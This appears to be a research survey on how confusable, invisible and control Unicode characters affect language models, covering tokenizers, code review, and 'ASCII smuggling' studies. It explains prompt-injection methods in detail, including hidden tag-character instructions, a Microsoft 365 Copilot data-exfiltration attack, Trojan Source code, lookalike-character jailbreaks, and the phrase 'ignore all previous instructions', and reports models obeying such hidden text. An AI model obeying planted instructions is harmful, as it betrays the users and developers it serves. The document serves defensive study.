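Anthropic's tokenizer is harder to check. According to paultendo, the company has published no details of it since Claude 3, and the claim that it probably doesn't normalize text is only a guess. Outsiders can get a text's token count from Anthropic's servers, and the developer Willison (2026) used such counts to conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 was apparently the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer. But the counts don't show which bytes are in each token. The tokenizer explanation for Claude's behaviour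 is therefore still a hypothesis, and a finding about one Claude version may not apply to a later one.

### When a model writes invalid text

A model's output goes through the process in reverse. The model chooses tokens, and other software joins their bytes and decodes them into characters. UTF-8 has strict rules about which bytes can follow one another. For example, D0 must come before a byte between 80 and BF. On its own, D0 is "ill-formed", meaning it doesn't represent any character.

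Firestone and colleagues proved that if a vocabulary contains even one ill-formed token, a model using it can produce ill-formed text. The proof rests on the fact that the vocabulary allows any sequence of its tokens, including the ill-formed token alone. The result also covers byte-fallback tokenizers, because many of their single-byte tokens are ill-formed. It does not establish how often a trained model produces such text.

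They also proved that decoding tokens separately can give a different result from joining them before decoding. The mathematical symbol "∀" has the bytes E2 88 80, which a tokenizer may split into E2 88 and 80. Software that joins the tokens before decoding them gets the symbol. Software that decodes each token as it arrives finds two invalid fragments and usually replaces them with U+FFFD, the "replacement character" (often shown as a question mark in a diamond), which loses the original bytes.

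Several programs that run language models on servers, including vLLM and SGLang, produced garbled text because they decoded tokens before a character was complete. Their developers adopted a fix that holds text back until a token ends where a character ends. Firestone and colleagues found a related fault in SynCode, a tool that makes a model's output follow a chosen grammar. An older version that worked with characters crashed on all 100 tests that asked for an emoji. After they rewrote it to work with bytes, it crashed on none and gave the right emoji in 62.

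A coding agent's edits pass through similar software before they reach a file. If that software rejects ill-formed text, the edit fails and the agent can try again. If it inserts replacement characters, it may damage a name or message the agent was only supposed to copy. Deleting the invalid bytes is riskier, because the text on either side joins up and may take on a new meaning. Firestone and colleagues quote the Unicode standard's warning that this is "especially dangerous in the context of textual formats that carry embedded program code". A security check run before the deletion would also have examined different text from what ends up in the file.

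Code written entirely in ASCII is much less exposed, because each character is a single valid byte. The risk is greater in files with emoji, mathematical symbols or scripts such as Devanagari, where one character may span several tokens. The failures that Firestone and colleagues describe in these programs were accidents rather than attacks. Even so, software that writes an agent's edits should join all the bytes first and refuse to save the result if it isn't valid UTF-8.

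### Do models that read bytes do better?

If the tokenizer's merges cause the trouble, a model that receives each byte separately should handle unusual characters better. Altıntaş and colleagues tested this by training fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, starting values and source of training text but different tokenizers. One used the tokenizer from ByT5, a Google model that reads individual bytes.

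The researchers asked the models easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and then altered the questions. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model lost after each kind of change. A negative number means accuracy improved. Each row is named after a tokenizer, so the GPT-4o row is for a small research model that uses GPT-4o's tokenizer, not GPT-4o itself.

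| Tokenizer | Lookalike letters, English | Zero-width characters, Farsi | Zero-width characters, Chinese | Decorative letters, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 6 | 32 | −11 | 58 |
| Phi-3 | 3 | 21 | −6 | 62 |
| XGLM | 3 | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 23 | −3 | 62 |
| Qwen-3 | 11 | 38 | 11 | 63 |
| Aya | 28 | 23 | −14 | 63 |
| Average of all 14 | 11 | 24 | −1 | 59 |

The byte-level model did better than average with lookalike letters, but so did several models with ordinary tokenizers. It did worse than average with zero-width characters in Farsi, where they are part of normal spelling. It failed on decorative letters about as often as nearly all the other models. Only XGLM avoided most of these failures, because its tokenizer first converts decorative letters to plain ones. The English set was based on only 40 questions, so a gap of a few percentage points may reflect one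 or two answers.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer's design matters more than the model's size. This fits their results for decorative letters, where models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer lost between 57% and 60% of their accuracy at three sizes. It fits less well for the "noise" category, which includes lookalikes, typing mistakes and scanning errors. There the loss in English fell from 20% in the smallest model to 9% in the largest, with 7 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B-Base, a commercial-scale model trained on far more text, lost nothing in this category, while the small research model with the Qwen-3 tokenizer lost 16%. The two models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a larger, better-trained model can overcome much of the disruption.

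Two newer designs, the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo, read bytes and learn how to group them. Neither had a clear advantage in the tests. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned grouping may have the same weaknesses as a tokenizer when the training text contains few examples of a disturbance.

Other experiments favour byte-level models more strongly, though none tested lookalike letters. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compared models with 7 billion parameters on short programming problems, before and after changes that preserved each problem's meaning. The byte-level model scored lower than the model with a tokenizer on the original problems (26.2 against 32.9) but higher on the altered ones (18.7 against 14.9). Most of its advantage came from changes to spacing and indentation.

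*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) tested whether extra training could close the gap. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B on altered text, including text with letters spaced apart. After ten passes through the training examples, the version with an ordinary tokenizer still scored 46.59 on the spaced text, while a byte-level version improved from 48.78 to 56.07. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles inserting invisible characters between letters, and it suggests that a fixed vocabulary can limit what a model learns from such text.

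The tokenizer is therefore one cause of the difficulty, but using bytes instead of tokens doesn't make lookalike characters identical. If `scope` is spelled with a Cyrillic "о", a byte-level model receives the usual bytes for the other letters, but D0 BE where the normal spelling has 6F. It has to learn from training whether that difference is a spelling mistake or a different name.

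## Do confusable characters mislead models that read code?

A lookalike letter may stop a model from understanding a word that any person could read, or the model may recover the intended word so easily that it overlooks the substitution. Most experiments have tested whether models understand the altered text. In code, overlooking the substitution is usually worse, because the compiler treats the altered name as a different name.

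### The 2021 attacks on language models

Trojan Source grew out of research on models that translate and classify ordinary text. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) altered sentences in ways a reader could not see and measured the effect on eight models, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft. The tasks, none of which involved code, were translating English into French, detecting abusive comments, judging whether one sentence followed from another, picking out names and classifying emotions.

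The researchers used confusable, invisible, bidirectional control and deletion characters. For each sentence, a program created 32 altered versions, kept the ones that did the most damage and varied them for up to ten rounds. The program needed only the model's answers, not access to its internal workings. Finding a damaging version of one sentence for the translation model took about seven minutes on average.

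Five changes to a sentence let the researchers choose the sentence-comparison model's answer in up to 80% of attempts. About a third of attempts would have succeeded without any changes, because one of the three possible target answers was the correct one. Attacks on the model that picked out names succeeded up to 90% of the time. Lookalike characters, reordering and deletions cut the performance of IBM's abuse detector by up to 75%. Zero-width characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokenizer discarded them.

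Boucher and colleagues attributed much of the damage to "unknown" tokens. Most current large models don't need these tokens, so the 2021 results don't apply directly to those models.

Smaller models are still easy to disrupt. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a test of a detector that uses RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to identify AI-written text. The detector caught every unaltered text. When the researchers replaced 5% of the characters with lookalikes, about 14 per text, 13% of the texts escaped detection. The share that escaped rose to 41% when they replaced 20% of the characters, and replacing more made no further difference.

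This matters for larger systems because developers sometimes use a small classifier to screen out malicious text before it reaches a large model. The classifier may miss a passage that the large model then reads without difficulty.

### A yes-or-no test on JavaScript

In an experiment first posted in December 2024, researchers applied the same four kinds of change to 300 JavaScript solutions to problems on LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They showed each solution to three OpenAI models with a description of what the code should do, and asked whether the two matched. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No".

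The researchers altered the code at five levels, from 20% to 100%. For most types of change, the level was a percentage of all the characters in the program. For lookalikes, it was a percentage of only the characters that had a suitable lookalike, so the same level altered fewer characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the lowest and highest levels.

| Kind of change | GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | GPT-4o, May 2024 version |
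|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lookalikes, 20% | 87 | 84 | 1 |
| Lookalikes, 100% | 68 | 64 | 0.3 |
| Invisible characters, 20% | 66 | 66 | 1 |
| Invisible characters, 100% | 48 | 57 | 0 |
| Reordering, 20% | 73 | 46 | 1 |
| Reordering, 100% | 16 | 22 | 2 |
| Deletion characters, 20% | 60 | 35 | 1 |
| Deletion characters, 100% | 15 | 11 | 1 |

The GPT-3.5 models' performance declined gradually, and lookalike characters harmed it least. GPT-4o, the newer and more capable model, answered only 51 of 6,000 questions about altered code correctly, and the kind and amount of change made almost no difference to its results.

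Every description matched its original solution, so the correct answer was always "yes", and a model that always gave that answer without reading the code would have scored 100% throughout. The perfect scores on clean code therefore don't prove that the models understood it. GPT-3.5's scores may have declined more slowly partly because it tended to answer "yes", so the results don't establish that GPT-4o understood altered code less well.

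"No" was also a reasonable answer in many cases. JavaScript recognizes the word `function` only in Latin letters, so a program with a lookalike in that word won't run and therefore doesn't do what its description says. The researchers acknowledged that some of their altered code might not compile, but they wanted to know whether a model could ignore the alterations, as a person looking at the screen would, and follow the original intention.

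They also suggested a more favourable explanation, that GPT-4o might have detected the unusual characters and rejected the code because of some built-in safeguard. But they could not determine why it had answered "no". A fixed safeguard would explain why 20% and 100% gave the same result, but so would an ordinary judgement that the code was broken, and it is impossible to tell which from one-word answers.

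The researchers wrote that they recorded the confidence of each wrong answer as −100, yet GPT-4o averaged about −18 when nearly all its answers were wrong. The averages make more sense if the researchers subtracted 100 from the percentage probability of the wrong answer. In that case, GPT-4o gave its "no" a probability of about 82%, close to the 81% it gave "yes" on clean code. The similar probabilities are a small clue that GPT-4o had made a settled judgement rather than become confused, but they don't show the reason for that judgement.

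The dangerous mistake for a code reviewer is to approve a program that does something other than what it appears to do. The experiment could not measure that mistake, because "yes" was the right answer for every program by the researchers' standard. They did suggest that it might happen when code is copied, since copying can remove unusual characters, and a model might then approve one version of a program while a developer runs another. But GPT-4o rejected almost everything, which in that situation would have wasted the developer's time without letting anything harmful through.

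The results show that altering a small share of characters can completely change a model's answer to a simple question about code, but not that the model was deceived. The newest model tested dates from May 2024.

### How much alteration can a model read through?

Other experiments asked models to do something with altered text, which shows more clearly whether they understood it. In *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, Daniel and Pal (2024) tested fifteen models with decorative alphabets, such as circled letters and the double-struck letters used in mathematics. Llama 2 70B mistook the prompt "Can you understand me?" in double-struck letters for a question about linear algebra. GPT-3.5 treated text in most of the alphabets as a request for a Python program. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku could read and write many of the alphabets.

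By the following year, some models could read far more heavily altered text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark in exam questions, hoping to stop students from copying the questions into a chatbot. Their tests included 100 programming problems from Luogu, a Chinese programming website, and GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

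With one invisible character after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on the maths problems fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. With three, it still solved 70.6%, and its score on the programming problems fell from 60.8 to 40.8. Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, fell much further, from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character and to 2.2% with three. Llama models performed very poorly with the added characters. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones.

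Invisible characters break words into single letters and surround those letters with irrelevant tokens. To test the first effect alone, the researchers gave the models ordinary text with every letter as its own token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, so breaking up the words did little harm on its own, and the irrelevant tokens caused most of the difficulty.

Zhuo and colleagues then examined how Qwen3-30B recovered the original text. With one invisible character after each visible one, the model wrote out the problem without the invisible characters in about two-thirds of its answers, but only a third of those copies were accurate. The model solved the problem 93% of the time when its copy was accurate and 28% of the time when it contained mistakes.

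The model wrote these copies in whole words instead of going through the text letter by letter and skipping the characters that didn't belong, even when the researchers gave it an example of the letter-by-letter method. They concluded that the model probably works out the meaning first and then writes the clean text from it. Some of its internal components also concentrated on the visible characters, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

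This way of reading works well for a maths problem in English, where the surrounding words make the meaning clear. It is less safe for code, where the model is likely to copy `scоpe` with a Cyrillic "о" as the ordinary `scope`.

A direct instruction to remove the unwanted characters raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0% when it answered without prior reasoning, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. The model therefore had some ability that it did not use unless prompted. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction to each problem lowered the model's accuracy with reasoning from 57.5% to 22.3%, but did not lower its accuracy on clean problems. Source files are often much longer than these problems, but a real attacker would have no reason to put an invisible character after every letter.

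*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested models' safety training rather than their ability to read code. It disguised harmful requests in several ways and counted how often seven open models complied. When the requests were disguised with lookalike characters and decorative letters, the compliance rate ranged from 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 92% for Mistral 7B. Among four DeepSeek models, the rate did not consistently rise or fall with size. It was 80% at 7 billion parameters, 26% at 8 billion, 86% at 14 billion and 56% at 32 billion.

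A model generally has to understand a disguised request to comply with it, so Mistral's 92% is evidence that it could read the altered letters and that its safety training failed to stop it from complying. The low rate for gpt-oss-20b is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized the requests and refused them, or may not have understood them. The rates also include any harmful answers that each model would have given to the same requests in ordinary letters. The rates are some evidence about the safety of these models, but little evidence about whether a lookalike name in a program would mislead them.

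### When a model repairs the wrong problem

A single well-placed change can still mislead a model that can read heavily altered text. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted homework questions that students could read but chatbots would answer wrongly. Simply replacing letters didn't work, because ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a familiar question even when nearly every character had changed and a person would have struggled to read it.

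The researchers suspected that the models had memorized the questions from textbooks. They deleted the word "rational" from a well-known question about multiplying a nonzero rational number by an irrational one. This changed the question without adding any unusual characters, but the models put the missing word back and proved the textbook result.

The researchers changed a detail of each familiar question where necessary and wrote the new detail with a lookalike character. In one textbook puzzle, the solver measures out water using an 8-gallon jug and two smaller ones. The researchers replaced the "8" with a character that looks like a "6", but Gemini still solved the puzzle with an 8-gallon jug. In another question, ChatGPT left out a lookalike "7" and proved the textbook statement about *xy* instead of the requested one about 7*xy*.

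One of ChatGPT's answers is particularly relevant to code review. The question was to find the sum of a series in which the first number had changed from 1 to a lookalike "7". ChatGPT wrote that some symbols had apparently not displayed correctly, but then treated the question as the standard one and solved that instead.

Adding more lookalikes sometimes helped the model. When the researchers changed all four numerators in the series, ChatGPT read the unfamiliar symbol as π, treated it as a common factor, and used the right method for the rest of the problem. The model could treat a single changed numerator as an error, but it had to treat four as part of the question.

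The researchers tested 69 questions and found a version of each that produced a wrong answer. They needed an average of 1.54 attempts and at most five for ChatGPT, and an average of 1.67 and at most twelve for Gemini. Each attempt altered about three characters on average.

The researchers chose lookalikes that the chatbots had failed to identify when asked directly, and kept trying questions until one worked, so these figures don't measure an ordinary error rate. They named the products but not the model versions, so nobody can tell which later models should do better. The experiment does show that a model can repair a heavily altered question and still get a lightly altered one wrong if it is predisposed toward a particular question.

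A model may also fill in what code usually does, because a sorting routine or a password check often resembles thousands of others. Lookalike digits are less of a threat in code, because Python and most other languages accept only ordinary digits in a number, so a program containing a lookalike would normally fail to run. But an agent also reads bug reports and written requirements, where no compiler checks the numbers.

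In the contract tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also correctly repaired lookalike characters without mentioning them. A code reviewer also has to report the lookalikes, because they may be the attack.

### Models as code reviewers

In the test closest to a real attack, described in *Trojan War against State-of-the-Art LLMs*, the blogger devansh asked several chatbots to predict the output of a Trojan Source program. A hidden "return" command in that program stops a function from subtracting money from a bank balance.

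ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all gave the right output for an ordinary version of the program. On the altered version, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek R1, GitHub Copilot, Llama 3.3, Mistral Nemo and Qwen 2.5 failed. Only Grok 2 answered correctly, and devansh considered its explanation "somewhat correct". The post is undated, but the test can't predate January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

The display order can't explain these failures if the chatbots received the program as text, with the "return" command in its stored position. They may have missed the command among the control characters, or they may have recognized a familiar kind of function and answered from its name and description. If the second explanation is right, they subtracted the money for the same reason that Gemini used the 8-gallon jug.

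The prompt made the task harder because it stated that the program was syntactically correct and required the output alone, with no explanation. A model that detected the control characters couldn't mention them, and most of the models couldn't work through the program in writing first. DeepSeek R1 normally reasons before it answers, but it failed too. The test also used only one program, which a coding agent could have run to see that the balance was unchanged. The test is a useful warning about chatbots from early 2025, but it doesn't measure how often code reviewers fail.

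The evidence on lookalike function names is less direct. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that models give too much weight to names when they interpret code, and that this problem persisted across all the models and remedies the researchers tested. A model with this tendency is likely to assume that a function does what its name suggests, so a lookalike of a trusted function could mislead it if it reads the altered name as the familiar one.

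*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) compared changes of different sizes, using short Python programming tasks. Five of six models performed best after changes to whole statements, such as a different kind of loop. They performed less well after changes to individual characters and worst after changes to words. This is also consistent with models relying on names, because changing a whole word removes more of its meaning than changing one letter. The tests measured how well models performed a task after a change, not whether they detected the change.

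More recent models are harder to mislead with ordinary text. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java. Each sample came in eight versions with different comments. Some comments falsely claimed, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. According to the paper's subtitle, the misleading comments failed, but the models missed some patterns of vulnerability.

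That result is encouraging because it suggests that current reviewers examine the code rather than simply relying on the comments. However, it doesn't cover lookalike names. A model can check a false comment against the code, but a lookalike name includes no explicit claim to check, and the code around it may be entirely normal.

A good test of lookalike characters would require more than a yes-or-no answer. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces MalPR-Bench, a set of malicious pull requests for testing automated reviewers. A reviewer must block the change and identify the vulnerability that justifies blocking it. Where possible, the benchmark pairs each malicious change with a corrected version, to catch reviewers that reject code merely because it deals with something sensitive.

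The same method would work for confusable characters. One pull request could call a harmful function through a lookalike name, and a matching one could call the real function. The reviewer would have to block the first, citing the altered character, and approve the second. The test should also include harmless code with Russian or Greek names, since a reviewer could otherwise score well by rejecting every non-Latin letter. GPT-4o would get little credit under these rules for rejecting nearly all altered JavaScript.

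There is little direct evidence on coding agents. The experiments described here tested models on questions, prose or isolated pieces of code. None gave an agent a whole project containing a lookalike name and recorded whether it reported the name, copied it or replaced it with the ordinary spelling. An agent has some advantages over a chatbot because it can run tests and read compiler errors, but it also has more chances to err because it may have to reproduce the same name many times. The results give reason to suspect that agents will sometimes overlook lookalikes, but they don't show how often.

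### Code read as an image

Agents sometimes receive code as images. A bug report may include a screenshot of an error message, and old documentation may exist only as scanned pages. A model that works from an image can't access the code points in the original file, so it has to infer the text from the characters' shapes, as a person does.

| Change in the file | Model reading the text | Model reading an image |
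|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letter | Receives a different character | Sees the same shape |
| Invisible character | Usually receives extra tokens | Sees nothing |
| Directional control | Receives the text in stored order | Sees the text in displayed order |
| Deletion character | Receives the overwritten text too | Sees only the text that remains visible |

The image column is based on software that follows the display instructions. If an editor shows control characters as numbers or highlights lookalikes, the numbers and highlights would also appear in a screenshot.

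In 2021, Boucher and colleagues tested a defence based on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text back into characters. They converted 500 altered sentences to images and ran OCR on them before giving the text to the translation model. This removed the effect of every invisible, directional and deletion character, and of most lookalikes. It also reduced translation quality by 6.2% on unaltered sentences because the OCR program made mistakes. The program misread lookalikes more often than ordinary letters, so the defence weakened as the number of lookalikes grew.

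Giving the model an image of the text is a sensible defence for translation, where the model should translate the visible sentence, but with code it would reproduce the deception, because the image shows what the attacker wants a reviewer to see. A model working from a screenshot of the bank program would see "return" as part of the note and reasonably expect the subtraction to run. It also couldn't distinguish the two functions that appear as `sayHello`.

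Uzbek uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters, sometimes in the same sentence. In *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026) measured how often lookalike letters caused errors in scanned technical reports that the program Tesseract had converted to text. In 5,204 lines, they found 359 cases where Tesseract had chosen characters of the right shape from the wrong alphabet. About half involved a single letter, and 32 involved an entire word.

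These errors were almost five times as dense on pages that mixed the alphabets as on pages that used only one. Better image quality didn't prevent them. The mixed pages that the researchers classed as noisy had the lowest overall error rate of any group, at 3.5% of characters, but still had the high density of lookalike errors. Most mixed pages came from modern reports with clear print, so the program recognized the shapes well, but it could not determine from the shapes alone which alphabet the writer had used.

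Context can help, but it can also lead a model to change text that was already correct. Ochilov and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, to correct the scanned text. It restored 52.4% of the lookalikes and introduced 1,132 new errors. A smaller byte-level model that they had trained on errors typical of these documents restored 91.3% and introduced 84. The system that used this smaller model also rejected any correction that changed more than three characters in a line.

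Tests on artificial errors overstated how well a correction method worked. A simple rule-based program restored 99.3% of the lookalikes that the researchers had inserted, but only 7.2% of those in the real scans, because the real errors followed a different pattern. Experiments that scatter lookalikes through code at random may be misleading in the same way, since an attacker would choose their positions.

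Many of Qwen's new errors were in technical strings such as "KMK 2.01.03-19". It read them as misspelled words and rewrote them, because the surrounding text didn't indicate the right spelling. Source code is full of similar strings, including version numbers, file names and abbreviated variable names. The Uzbek results come from an OCR program and a small language model, so they don't show how often a current model would misread a screenshot. But a screenshot doesn't contain code points, so even a model that read every shape correctly couldn't recover them. An agent that needs to check or copy a name should open the original file.

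## Do models follow instructions written in invisible characters?

In published tests, models follow invisible instructions anywhere from almost 0% to 100% of the time. The results vary so widely partly because some tests help the model decode the text, while others test a whole product that may filter out the invisible characters.

### How ASCII smuggling became known

Microsoft (2026) defines ASCII smuggling as the use of invisible characters, most often tag characters, to hide content in normal-looking text.

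Robust Intelligence (2024) dates the first public demonstration of the technique to 11 January 2024, when the security researcher Riley Goodside described it on Twitter. Goodside's example was an ordinary-looking text containing invisible instructions that made ChatGPT call the image generator DALL-E. A few days later, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, published a tool for creating and revealing such text. The tool, ASCII Smuggler, gave the technique its name.

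Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* pointed out that models could also write invisible text, which an attacker might use to send information out as well as to bring instructions in. The post also warned about systems that rely on a person to approve a model's actions, because someone who copies, forwards or approves text may unknowingly pass on hidden instructions.

Other researchers were surprised that models could read the characters at all. Language Log quotes an interview with the news site Ars Technica in which Joseph Thacker called the ability of GPT-4 and Claude Opus to understand them "really mind-blowing".

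In August 2024, Rehberger published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An email containing planted instructions could make Copilot write private information into a link using invisible characters. The user would see an ordinary link, but clicking it could send the information to the attacker. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by then, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024).

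The planted instructions included an example of invisible writing, which made Copilot better at producing it, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. An attacker can therefore supply some of the help a model needs. Rehberger advised Microsoft not to let Copilot interpret or display tag characters, and warned that clickable links would still enable scams and data theft.

The technique also has harmless uses. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) considers hiding text in a student assignment to identify answers copied from a chatbot. Tag characters suit this because they leave the visible wording unchanged.

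### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

These demonstrations showed that the technique could work, but not how often. Graves measured this in the Reverse CAPTCHA study, which hid text that a machine could read but a person looking at the screen could not. The name comes from the ordinary CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and machines can't.

The test used 30 trivia questions on subjects such as geography, food and astronomy. For each question, the invisible text told the model to give a harmless wrong answer, so the response showed whether the model had followed the invisible text.

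Graves prepared nine versions of each question, which made 270 test cases. One version was a control with no hidden text. The other eight combined two hiding methods, zero-width characters and tag characters, with four conditions:

| Condition | What the system prompt told the model | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Nothing about hidden text | Give a different answer |
| Partial hint | Certain code points were present and contained a hidden instruction | Give a different answer |
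| Full hint | The complete decoding rules | Give a different answer |
| Full hint with a hostile command | The complete decoding rules | Ignore all previous instructions and give a different answer |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually written by the developer of the product.

The study covered two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini, and three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Graves tested each with and without a tool for running Python code, and repeated every case at least three times. Including some extra pilot trials, this produced 8,308 responses. A program counted a response as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

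The table shows the average percentage of compliant answers across both hiding methods and all four conditions.

| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Graves also ranks the models in a list labelled "tools ON", which gives much lower figures, such as 47.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. That list appears to combine the trials with and without the tool.

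### How much depended on the hints

The averages overstate the danger in ordinary use, because three of the four conditions told the model about the hidden text. With neither a hint nor a code tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. Graves usually collected 90 answers for each combination of model, tool setting, hiding method and condition, so 11% is about ten answers.

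Models complied far more often when they had both the tool and a hint. Claude Opus 4 followed the harmless instructions in tag characters every time, and those in zero-width characters 48% to 68% of the time. GPT-5.2 followed those in zero-width characters 69% to 70% of the time, but almost never followed those in tag characters.

The hints may also have made the models more likely to obey. If a developer uses the system prompt to tell a model that a message contains a hidden instruction and how to decode it, the model may reasonably treat that instruction as one the developer wants followed. The high rates are good evidence that these models could decode invisible text, but weaker evidence that they would obey a stranger's hidden text against the developer's wishes. Graves similarly treats the trials with hints as a measure of capability and those without as a measure of "spontaneous susceptibility".

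Graves argues that the hints also represent a stronger attacker, who can influence the model's prompt as well as the document it reads. For example, an agent may load descriptions of tools or plugins that someone else wrote. This is a realistic concern, and the Copilot attack did include its own example. But an attacker who can put readable instructions in the prompt has less need for invisible ones, which would then mainly serve to hide the attacker's goal from anyone who checks the prompt.

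Graves reports that telling the model to ignore all previous instructions had mixed effects on compliance. Compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference could have been due to chance.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because every hostile command came with full decoding rules, whereas the averages for harmless instructions appear to include trials with partial or no hints, which would lower them. Claude Sonnet 4's increase may come from the better hints rather than the hostile wording. The decreases are more convincing, because Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often despite more help. They may have recognized the wording of a typical attack.

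### Why a code tool matters

Without a tool, a model has to convert a long string of unfamiliar tokens into letters without losing its place. A short program can do this exactly. Graves found that when models with the tool followed the hidden instructions, their responses usually contained code that decoded the characters.

Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 0.8% to 49.2% with the tool, although the hidden requests and the hints stayed the same. This suggests that without the tool, the model mostly failed to decode the text rather than refusing to follow it. Low compliance in a chatbot without tools is therefore poor evidence that the same model would be safe as a coding agent, since coding agents can usually run programs.

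An agent also has more reason to examine strange characters than a model answering a trivia question. If an unexpected character makes a program fail, a competent agent may print the code points and decode them. This is useful and could expose an attack, but it becomes dangerous if the agent treats the decoded text as a request from its user.

Graves suggests that developers treat code for decoding invisible characters as a warning sign. This could catch an agent just before it follows a hidden instruction. It would also flag an agent investigating a suspicious file for its user, so the warning should lead to a check rather than an automatic block.

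The experiment was also limited to two companies' models and included no open-weight ones, which anyone can download and inspect. It tested single questions rather than longer conversations. The results may not apply to harmful instructions, because a model that will give a harmless wrong answer may still refuse to delete a file or reveal a password.

The automatic grading also made mistakes. On control questions with no hidden text, the models' scores ranged from 62% to 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool, which Graves attributes mainly to wordy answers that the grading program failed to match. These errors probably changed the compliance rates somewhat, but they can't explain the large differences between trials with and without the tool.

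### Older models sometimes complied without hints

Other tests found much higher compliance without the kind of help Graves provided. In January 2025, the security company Trend Micro published results for seven models it accessed through Amazon Bedrock. It used a tag-character test from Garak, a program that checks language models for weaknesses.

| Model | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 |
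| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 31.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12.5 |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 6.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.1 |

In Trend Micro's example, the visible text was a question about the capital of France, and the invisible text was an instruction for the model to print an insult about itself instead, with no explanation of how to read the hidden characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* also reports that models often interpret tag characters directly as instructions, whereas attackers can tell a model how to decode other kinds of invisible text.

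The difference between 87.5% and 1.1% could have several causes. Anthropic may have made its newer models more resistant, or Graves's hidden requests may have been harder to follow. The two tests may also have graded answers differently. No model appears in both tests, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

Trend Micro's percentages are all multiples of one thirty-second, so each model probably received 32 prompts. With so few, the small differences near the bottom of the table mean little, but the difference between the first and last models is too large to be chance. Trend Micro sells a filter for this attack, so it had an interest in showing that the problem was serious. It says the filter reduced every model's rate to zero, which is plausible because blocking tag characters should stop an attack that depends on them.

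In the table, vulnerability doesn't consistently increase with capability, as it might if more capable models were better at working out what the characters spell. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three Claude 3 models, was the least vulnerable of them.

### The same model in different products

Most people use a model through a product, which may remove characters before the model receives them, add warnings to the model's instructions, or give it a code tool. A product can therefore be safer or more vulnerable than the model inside it.

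In 2025 the security company FireTail tested several chatbots with text hidden in tag characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack. FireTail later hid text in an emoji, and fewer products followed the hidden text (FireTail, 2026).

| Product | Tag characters, 2025 | Text hidden in an emoji, January 2026 |
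|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Resisted |
| ChatGPT | Resisted | Resisted |
| Claude | Resisted | Resisted |
| Copilot | Resisted | No result given |
| Meta's assistant | No result given | Resisted |

These yes-or-no results are limited because a product that resists an attack once may comply later, as Grok did on the second attempt. According to Cyber Security News, FireTail developed a way to detect these attacks after its 2025 tests, so it too had a commercial interest in the subject.

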